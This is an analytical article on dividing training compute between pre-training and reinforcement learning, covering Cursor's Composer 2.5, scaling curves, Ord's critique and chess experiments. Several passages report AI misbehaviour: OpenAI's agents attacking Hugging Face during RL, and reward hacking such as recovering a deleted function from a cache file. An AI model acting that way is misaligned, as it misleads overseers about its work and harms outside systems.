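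Cursor doesn't name the unit. FLOP seems most likely, because anyone can estimate a base model's FLOP from public figures, whereas Moonshot's chip-hours would be hard to compare with hours on Cursor's newer chips. If the 85% did refer to chip-hours on equally fast chips, and later training ran at half the utilisation, it would correspond to 74% of the FLOP. (Some of the computing also happens outside the training cluster. For Composer 2, Cursor's partner Fireworks AI generated the rollouts, and the agents ran their code on ordinary processors, which a FLOP count leaves out.)

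#### How large the base was

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot pre-trained its predecessor, K2, on about 15 trillion tokens, so at K2.5's size the first part of pre-training took

$$6 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 1.5\times10^{13} \approx 2.9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Moonshot has said that it turned K2 into K2.5 by continuing pre-training on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. The FLOP figures change by a factor of two depending on whether Cursor counted those tokens in the base.

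| | Base counted as 15 trillion tokens | Base counted as 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's pre-training (15%) | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's later training (85%) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten times the total | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

Reaching the lower compute figure for Cursor's training would take about 10,000 recent Nvidia chips running for two months at typical RL utilisation. The gap between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 was also two months, so the claim is at least physically plausible. Cursor did part of the training with faster, lower-precision arithmetic, which would reduce the number of chips needed.

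To use this much RL, Cursor needed a large supply of tasks. As Composer began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones, eventually using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase that has tests, the model has to rebuild the feature, and the tests check the result automatically. The model still sometimes got around the task, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Few subjects outside programming have tasks that are so easy to generate and check.

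#### A borrowed base

Moonshot paid for the base model and released it for others to use. All the compute Cursor supplied for Composer 2.5 went to later training. A company that gets its base model free has an obvious reason to spend its own money on later training, so the 85% figure is not a guide to how a lab should divide a budget that has to cover both stages.

Borrowing also makes the pre-training share for a single model a poor guide to the share across the industry. Suppose ten companies each took the same Kimi checkpoint and trained it as heavily as Cursor did. Pre-training would account for 15% of the compute behind each model. But Moonshot would have done that pre-training only once, so it would make up less than 2% of the eleven companies' combined compute for these models.

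Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times the total compute. Cursor says the companies will use Colossus 2, a cluster with computing power equal to a million H100 chips. If the whole cluster were available, it could do that much pre-training in about 9 to 18 days, which would leave room for a long RL stage.

Cursor has not disclosed how compute will be split for the new model. If the companies keep the old proportions, pre-training will still take 15%, but will use ten times as much compute as the K2.5 base did. If they do only as much later training as Composer 2.5 had and put the rest into the base, pre-training will take 91.5%. The plan is evidence that Cursor thinks a better base is worth paying for, even after getting so much out of additional training on a free one.

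### OpenAI's largest RL run

A safety problem prompted OpenAI's public statements about RL in 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

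So OpenAI has RL runs big enough to plan, rank by size and delay separately. According to the later statement, the larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra. The restarted run therefore should not count towards the compute of the model that OpenAI released on 3 September, six days after the restart.

Neither statement gives the run's FLOP, number of chips, duration or size relative to pre-training. "Largest" only compares it with OpenAI's other frontier RL runs. If pre-training for the relevant model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, an RL run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 9% of the combined compute, and one of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 67%. Either could be the largest RL run OpenAI had ever planned.

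The pause also doesn't show that RL used most of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI singled out RL and certain evaluations because models can run code and use tools in them, which gave its agents a way to reach outside systems. Ordinary pre-training doesn't require the model to take actions, so it poses much less of this risk, whatever its share of compute.

The new safeguards increase the compute used for RL. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all RL that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. With an overhead of 20% on inference, monitoring adds 5% to RL's FLOP if the developer trains on every rollout token, and 18% if generation takes as large a share of the compute as it does in the *Divergent Paths* run. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would include monitoring in a figure for RL compute.

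Astra's launch hasn't clarified the split, since OpenAI gave no compute figures for the separate stages. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), Brockman says a great deal of Astra's compute goes into safety and alignment, but OpenAI says that work included both changes to pre-training and more careful grading during RL. OpenAI also used other models to help supervise Astra's training, so anyone counting the compute would have to decide whether to include what those models used.

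### Specialised, open and closed models

Cursor has shown that a company building a specialised model can use several times as much compute on later training as went into the base model. Its model was for programming, where software can check the answers, and it started from a base model that someone else had trained. Both conditions favour a large RL share. Nvidia also started from someone else's base model, but its RL share was tiny, so using an existing base isn't enough to produce a large RL share.

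Developers have reported, or outside researchers have estimated, lower post-training shares for general open models, though DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is only a minimum. Some open developers may need less RL because they can train on reasoning from models already trained with it.

Closed frontier labs have the most influence on total compute, but their splits are the hardest to check. The clearest statement from one of them is xAI's July 2025 claim about Grok 4. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training far exceeds pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, but its estimate covers all of their compute, including experiments and customer use. OpenAI's statements about Astra neither confirm nor contradict that estimate.

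Absolute amounts of compute are easier to compare across these groups than percentages. Cursor's later training for Composer 2.5 took 27 to 54 times as many FLOP as R1's RL sixteen months earlier. That is tenfold growth every 9 to 11 months, much slower than the tenfold every three to five months that Epoch AI inferred from o1 and o3. However, the comparison is between two different companies and includes some continued pre-training. If a lab pre-trained a frontier model with 10²⁷ FLOP and then did as much later training as Cursor, the later training would be only about 2% to 3% of the total.

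## How quickly the gains from more reinforcement learning shrink

Cursor used 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 and gained 6.2 points, or a little under 5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the next 17 points would have taken nearly 4,000 times as much RL again. Cursor gained them from a new base model and further training on it. However, two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and RL is harder to forecast than pre-training.

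In RL, unlike in pre-training, the model generates its own data, so each update changes what it will learn from next. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome also depends on how hard the tasks are for the base model. When the base model already succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts, it tended to settle on one way of answering too early, and the researchers had to add penalties that kept its answers varied. When it succeeded in at most 6%, the same penalties made training unstable, so a recipe that works for one pairing of model and tasks can fail for another.

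### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips trying to make RL predictable. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates, and fitted this curve to the average pass rate:

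$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and then trained for another 50,000 to check it. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. With the *B* of 1.7 from the same fit, returns shrink like this:

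| RL compute, relative to *C*<sub>mid</sub> | Share of the possible gain reached | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 24% | |
| Equal | 50% | 26 points |
| 2 times | 76% | 26 points |
| 4 times | 91% | 15 points |
| 8 times | 97% | 6 points |
| 16 times | 99% | 2 points |

When RL is run on a fixed set of tasks, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only about 13 times as much compute. For pre-training on text, the Chinchilla exponents imply that each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable error. The comparison is loose, because pass rates and prediction errors are different measures. But it suggests that most of the gains from RL on a fixed set of tasks come within a few doublings, while pre-training gives smaller gains for much longer.

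Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, the type of curve pre-training researchers normally fit. Fitted to the same stretch of the long run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When they dropped some of the early data, the prediction fell to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 both times.

(DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on older H800 chips, for the RL of R1-Zero, a sibling of R1. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of pre-training compute, far below Epoch AI's 20% for R1. Even at the H800's peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 hours would supply only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Epoch AI's 6 × 10²³ was probably too high unless R1 took much more RL than R1-Zero.)

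### How far ahead the curve can forecast

Khatri and colleagues predicted results at twice the compute used to fit their curve for the 8-billion-parameter model, and at nearly three times for a larger one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports reliable forecasts up to twice the compute in maths, with more variation in coding and planning. Labs that multiply RL compute by ten from one model to the next are well outside that range.

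Most researchers can't afford runs long enough to see the plateau. Shen and colleagues could not pin down *A* in their chess experiments, so they fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute, and used its slope in a law that covers both stages. The S-curve gives that slope as

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = B\,\frac{(R-R_0)(A-R)}{A-R_0}$$

The slope is small near the start, largest halfway up, and small again near the ceiling. In the middle of the curve, every tenfold increase in compute seems to add the same number of points, so a lab with data only from that part has little idea how soon the gains will stop.

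The ceiling can also move. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends asking whether a benchmark gain came from a higher ceiling, faster progress toward the old one, or a change in the measurement. An *A* of 0.645 is the limit for one model, one set of problems and one recipe. A lab that reaches such a limit can change any of the three, and changing the model may well involve more pre-training.

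### Dividing RL compute among problems, attempts and updates

A lab that has settled its RL budget still has to decide how to use it. Cheng and colleagues measure the budget in attempts, which they write as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where *B*<sub>p</sub> is the number of problems in each update, *n* the number of attempts at each problem, and *M* the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, about a million attempts could pay for 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

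They used about 120,000 H200 chip-hours to compare such choices on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best *n* rose with the budget, then stopped rising. On the easier problems it stopped at 512, and going as high as 2,048 didn't help. On harder problems it stopped sooner, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved.

On the easy set, more attempts per problem mainly made the model more consistent, while on the hard set they let it solve problems it had previously always failed. They also reduced interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they only compared values from 8 to 32.

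The number of problems limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, performance was best at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model overfitted and did worse on new problems. A lab with few tasks therefore can't make up for the shortage just by attempting each one more often.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the FLOP differently, into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. A program that checks answers uses almost no compute, but a second model that grades each step of the reasoning can use a lot. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the training reward was highest when updates took about 72% of the compute with a checking program and 44% with a grading model. The best split was different for other measures.

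Their experiments were small, training only a small set of added parameters, with two attempts per problem and 250 test questions from each of two benchmarks. The best accuracies under different reward systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a gap of eight questions in 500, which could easily be chance. The bookkeeping is still useful, because two labs that each report 10²⁵ FLOP of RL may have done very different amounts of learning with it.

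*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in RL compute. If that holds for much larger runs, labs will be able to choose these settings from small trials, as they already do for pre-training.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord has made the best-known case that RL scales badly. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he begins by comparing how much information a model receives in pre-training and in RL. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Once a model can predict text fairly well, most tokens give it less information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt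 is.

It receives the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. With a success rate *p*, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Take a model that succeeds once in ten attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. The result of an attempt carries 0.47 bits, or 0.000047 bits per generated token. Pre-training supplies about 64,000 times as much per token. Since RL also takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, pre-training supplies about 85,000 times as much per FLOP. For an agent that writes a million tokens and succeeds half the time, the ratio is about 4 million.

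Suppose a whole training run uses two trillion RL tokens, in attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At one bit per attempt, the most it can give is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Fifteen trillion pre-training tokens at 3 bits each give 5.6 terabytes.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from pre-training text than the limit allows. Partial scores could also give RL more than one bit per attempt. Information varies in value too, and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. His best guess is that RL makes models much better at the tasks labs choose to train on, but brings fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pre-training.

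*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose writer at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, develops the point about value. It argues that most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to finishing a given task, while an RL reward concerns only that task. Its best evidence is that a model trained to imitate its own successful attempts improves less than one trained with RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token, as pre-training does. RL can also produce strong gains in as few as ten updates.

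The same post accepts that a few bits of information can only change a model a little. RL works when a strong base model is already close to succeeding, and it could not teach a model language from scratch. Labs therefore use mid-training to bring the model close enough. On this account, pre-training and RL complement each other, so cutting pre-training too far would make each unit of RL less useful.

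We also can't work out how quickly the gains shrink by counting bits. If RL always needed 85,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic compute scale would be shifted to the right but just as steep. The curve becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as training goes on, as it would if attempts got longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates.

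### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's estimate of the slope comes from two graphs of scores on the AIME maths competition that OpenAI published with o1. As Epoch AI summarises them, 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%. Calculating from the RL percentages above gives about 4,000 times, which is close enough given how roughly the graph can be read. He finds a similar slope in OpenAI's graph for o3.

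Pre-training compute grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier research suggests that getting the same gain by letting a model think longer takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many, or six, so Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one such step.

This last figure is much less reliable than the first. It comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates, and a small error in either grows very large over six powers of ten. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases instead of twice as many, the answer would be about 30,000.

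The argument about compute requirements holds up better, because it depends more on RL's starting size than on its exact slope. Tenfold increases in RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5.

### Longer answers

Ord also argues that most of the early gain from RL came from models reasoning for longer when used. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Epoch AI had done when it credited the gain about equally to training and thinking time. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model's answers were about twice as long, so Ord estimated how well it would do with answers as short as the older model's.

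| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. The lab trains the model once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every question a customer asks. Ord therefore expects inference to use much of the compute that might otherwise have gone to training.

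How far it makes sense to scale RL depends on how heavily customers use the model. Ord estimates that ten times more RL gives about the same improvement as tripling the tokens in each answer. Suppose a lab has used 100 units of compute on pre-training and 10 on RL, and expects to use 100 serving the model over its life. Ten times more RL adds 90 units, while tripling the length of answers adds 200, so RL takes less compute. For the next improvement, RL would add 900 units, while longer answers would still add only 200. If the lab then chooses longer answers, it ends up using 300 units on serving and 100 each on pre-training and RL, so neither stage takes most of the training compute.

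If the lab expects to use 1,000 units on serving, tripling the answers adds 2,000 units, which makes the second increase in RL worthwhile. A very popular model therefore justifies more RL, even if Ord is right about the slope.

More RL and longer thinking time also aren't fully interchangeable. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some tasks their predecessors could not do with any amount of thinking time. A lab that wants to sell those abilities has to do the RL first and then pay to generate the long answers too.

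### Thin data and falling prices

In February 2026 Epoch AI agreed that longer outputs account for much of the gain from RL, but it doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes come from a handful of data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues found that their own recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one, though at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training.

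Epoch AI also expects the burden of long answers to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $2,000 after two years. If prices fell tenfold a year, it would cost $500.

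Epoch AI has doubts about this trend. The measured savings may be too large, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Making old abilities cheaper also doesn't make new ones cheaper, so a lab competing to have the best model will keep paying for long answers at the frontier.

Other critics of Ord think growth in total compute will slow. By one estimate, training compute grew about 12-fold every two years from 2022 to 2026 while its cost grew sixfold, and investors can't fund that for much longer. A slowdown would end the easy growth RL had while it was small, but it would also limit spending on pre-training, so it wouldn't by itself favour either stage.

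### The supply of good tasks

A lab needs tasks worth training on, even with plenty of compute and a steep curve. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at frontier labs, newer labs and start-ups that build RL environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, and exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five.

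The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If all of that went on tasks costing $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that labs use about $2,400 of compute on each task, so training on them would take between $1.2 billion and $12 billion of compute. Compute is nearly the whole cost of using a $200 task, but a $2,000 task costs almost as much as the compute, and doubling RL by buying new tasks at that price would nearly double spending on both.

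Barber and Denain still expect spending on compute to far exceed spending on environments, since OpenAI's R&D compute alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. The quality of the environments seems to be a bigger problem than money. Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix. One start-up founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A lab that buys a bad task loses both the money it paid and the compute it used on the task.

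Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of having no successes, in which case the model learns nothing from it. With 64 attempts, that chance falls to 27%. One person suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A lab therefore uses up its tasks as the model improves and needs a steady supply of harder ones.

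Models can write some of these tasks themselves. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model wrote practice problems to help it prove a set of target theorems. The share of theorems it had proved still followed an S-curve with a ceiling, so generating problems did not remove the limit in that setting. Some of the newer demand is for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, where a model can't easily write and check its own problems.

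A shortage of tasks could raise or lower RL's share of compute. A lab might repeat the tasks it has, using more compute for smaller gains, or it might move the compute to pre-training or serving. Labs also use RL environments to produce successful attempts for mid-training, and some of that compute may count as pre-training.

### Waiting for long tasks

Long tasks limit how quickly a model can learn, even with more money or more tasks, because it has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback each month.

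The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates. Microsoft AI reported a median of 93 minutes for software engineering attempts. If each update had to wait for attempts of that length, the run would take 478 days. Khatri and colleagues' system let training run up to eight updates ahead of the attempts, which would cut the wait to about 60 days. If attempts lasted a month, the same number of updates would take 77 years, even with training running eight updates ahead.

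A lab wouldn't need that many updates for every skill. With a hundred updates and the same overlap, training on month-long attempts would take about a year. A model may also need only hours for a project that takes a person a month. The limit matters most when a task has to wait for events outside the computer, as in a laboratory experiment or a sales campaign, because the chips would be idle much of the time.

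Cheng and colleagues found that running more attempts in parallel could not replace further updates, and that the best number of attempts per problem eventually stopped rising. Labs can score parts of a long project or train on shorter pieces of it. Scoring a project halfway through gives the model a second piece of feedback from the same attempt. But someone has to work out what good progress looks like at that point, and the model may learn to meet that standard without finishing the project.

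## How a fixed budget should be divided between the two stages

RL and pre-training both yield smaller gains as a lab does more of them. A lab with a fixed budget does best when the last unit of compute would add the same amount of ability in either stage. The best split depends on how fast each stage's gains shrink and how much each stage helps the other.

### A toy model

An invented formula can illustrate both effects. Suppose a model's ability depends on its pre-training compute *P* and its RL compute *R* as

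$$\text{ability} = a\ln P + b\ln R$$

Each doubling of *P* then adds the same amount of ability, and so does each doubling of *R*. One more unit of pre-training adds *a*/*P*, and one more unit of RL adds *b*/*R*. If *P* + *R* is fixed, the lab does best when these are equal, which makes RL's share

$$\frac{R}{P+R} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, RL should take 25% of the budget, however large the budget is. A moderately wrong split wastes fairly little compute. A lab that used half its compute on RL would need 14% more compute overall to match the best split, and one that used 10% on RL would need 10% more.

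The 25% is a share of whichever resource the lab has a fixed amount of. If that resource is chip-hours, and RL runs at half the utilisation of pre-training, RL should still take 25% of the chip-hours, but that is only 14% of the FLOP.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a better base model learns faster from RL. A third term adds it:

$$\text{ability} = a\ln P + b\ln R + c\,\ln P\,\ln R$$

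Pre-training and RL now each increase the gain from the other. As the budget rises, this shared term outweighs *a* and *b*, and the best split moves towards half and half. With *c* at 0.2, RL's best share rises from 30% of a budget of 10 units to 35% of 1,000 units and 39% of 100,000 units.

That trend lasts only until one stage saturates. If RL stops helping after 1,000 units because it has reached the top of its S-shaped curve, its best share of a 100,000-unit budget falls to 1%. If pre-training stops helping at 1,000 units instead, RL's best share rises to 99%.

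### Measuring the trade-off with chess

Shen and colleagues designed their chess experiments to measure how the two stages interact. Even small models can play chess reasonably well, so the researchers could train many of them through every stage. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess.

Before RL, each model learned to write out a reasoning trace in chess moves and then choose one line of play. To make the example traces, the researchers had a 200-million-parameter model propose several ways each puzzle might continue, and listed these one after another. They then ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

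For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute for RL that gave the best pass@1 (the fraction of puzzles solved on the first attempt) rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, stopping pre-training early to leave more compute for RL did not help, because the extra RL could not make up for the weaker starting model.

That rise overstates the trend for a real lab. A 20-million-parameter model gains less and less from more games, so RL looks better partly because the model is too small for the budget. A lab with more compute would also train a larger model. To allow for this, Shen and colleagues fitted a law that covers both stages:

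$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T) = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *R* is pass@1 after *C*<sub>RL</sub> FLOP of RL, and *L* is the base model's log-perplexity on unseen games, which depends on its parameters *N* and training tokens *T*. The function *f* converts that error into the pass@1 expected after a reference amount of RL, *C*<sub>ref</sub>, which they set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. They gave the two functions these forms, with constants fitted to the runs:

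$$f(L) = \alpha_f + \beta_f e^{-\gamma_f L}, \qquad g(N,T) = \alpha_g + \beta_g\log_{10}T + \gamma_g\log_{10}N$$

A base model's log-perplexity predicted its score after RL very well, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value at the highest RL compute. The slope *g*, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, was noisier, but it rose by about 1.7 points with ten times as many pre-training tokens. In the toy model, this corresponds to a positive *c*.

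Shen and colleagues then used the law to score about 400 splits of each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes. RL's best share rose from about 20% of FLOP at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Splits some way from the best one did nearly as well, as in the toy model, but the whole range of good splits moved towards RL as the budget grew.

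More pre-training also raised the level at which RL performance plateaued. Shen and colleagues could estimate this plateau only for the 20-million-parameter model, where it ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved across ten runs.

The best split also depends on which score the lab wants to raise. On pass@16, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, RL raised the smallest model's score but barely changed the larger models' scores, and sometimes lowered them slightly. Using the same compute for more pre-training often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

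Shen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds outside chess by training a language model with about 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical web text. They saved 14 versions with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL recipe. Versions with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. This supports the idea that the two stages interact, but the researchers did not calculate the best split for maths.

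### Why the law stops short of frontier budgets

The largest budget in the chess calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of a frontier run in late 2026. If RL's best share kept rising with model size as it did between 50 million and 680 million parameters, it would reach about 43% at 100 billion parameters. But the law's predictions were already getting worse at the top of the tested range. When Shen and colleagues left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times as large as when they left out any other size.

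The law's shape also favours RL at very large budgets. Log-perplexity cannot fall below a floor, so *f* has a maximum and the direct gain from pre-training eventually stops. The RL term is a straight line that never levels off, so it would eventually predict that the model solves more than 100% of the puzzles. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that RL gains are unlimited.

Chess is also a narrow subject. The models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, each puzzle had one accepted solution, and none of the tasks needed the general knowledge that a language model gets from pre-training.

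### Whether RL sharpens or discovers

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move apart because RL may make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it almost always solves both. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.05%, average pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 56%.

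In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL did better on the first attempt at maths, programming and visual reasoning problems, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

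Lucky guesses could have produced that result, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest questions. In one set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that current RL methods draw on reasoning that the base model can already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, extended the range of problems it could solve. They thought better RL methods, with more scale and longer interaction with an environment, might also do so.

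Some later evidence for sharpening is much weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the matter "decisive" after an experiment costing about three dollars, in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

#### What the fall in pass@k can hide

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lower pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. Developers commonly run eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing all 256 attempts is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives.

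In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on the same set of maths problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If every pass took about the same compute, the last three-quarters of the RL budget raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points. Part of the apparent limit on RL therefore came from a wasteful training recipe.

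Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts did become solvable during training, though more problems moved the other way. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct attempt to reward, that training could only discourage wrong answers. (Methods that score each attempt against the others in its group get no signal from such problems.)

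*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems the base model solves only occasionally. At a 1% success rate, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail, and RL may strengthen a wrong approach before the model finds a right one.

Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move, but by the end of RL its first choice was the correct move.

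If RL only sharpened the model's existing move probabilities, raising them all to a single power and rescaling them would reproduce its effect. For one 50-million-parameter model, the best choice of power closed only 17% of the gap between the model before and after RL.

#### Combining old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL teaches new skills, mainly by combining old ones. They used functions that transform a string of letters. One function might rotate the string, and another might shift each letter along the alphabet. Models that knew the separate functions learned through RL to apply one to the output of another. Next-token training on the same data did not give the same results.

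The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also addresses the pass@k evidence. With more attempts, RL's advantage could shrink on easy problems but grew on difficult ones.

RL still needs a starting model with some ability at the task. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combined functions raised it to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget of the RL-only runs. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that RL made models better at combining skills after supervised training had taught them the individual skills.

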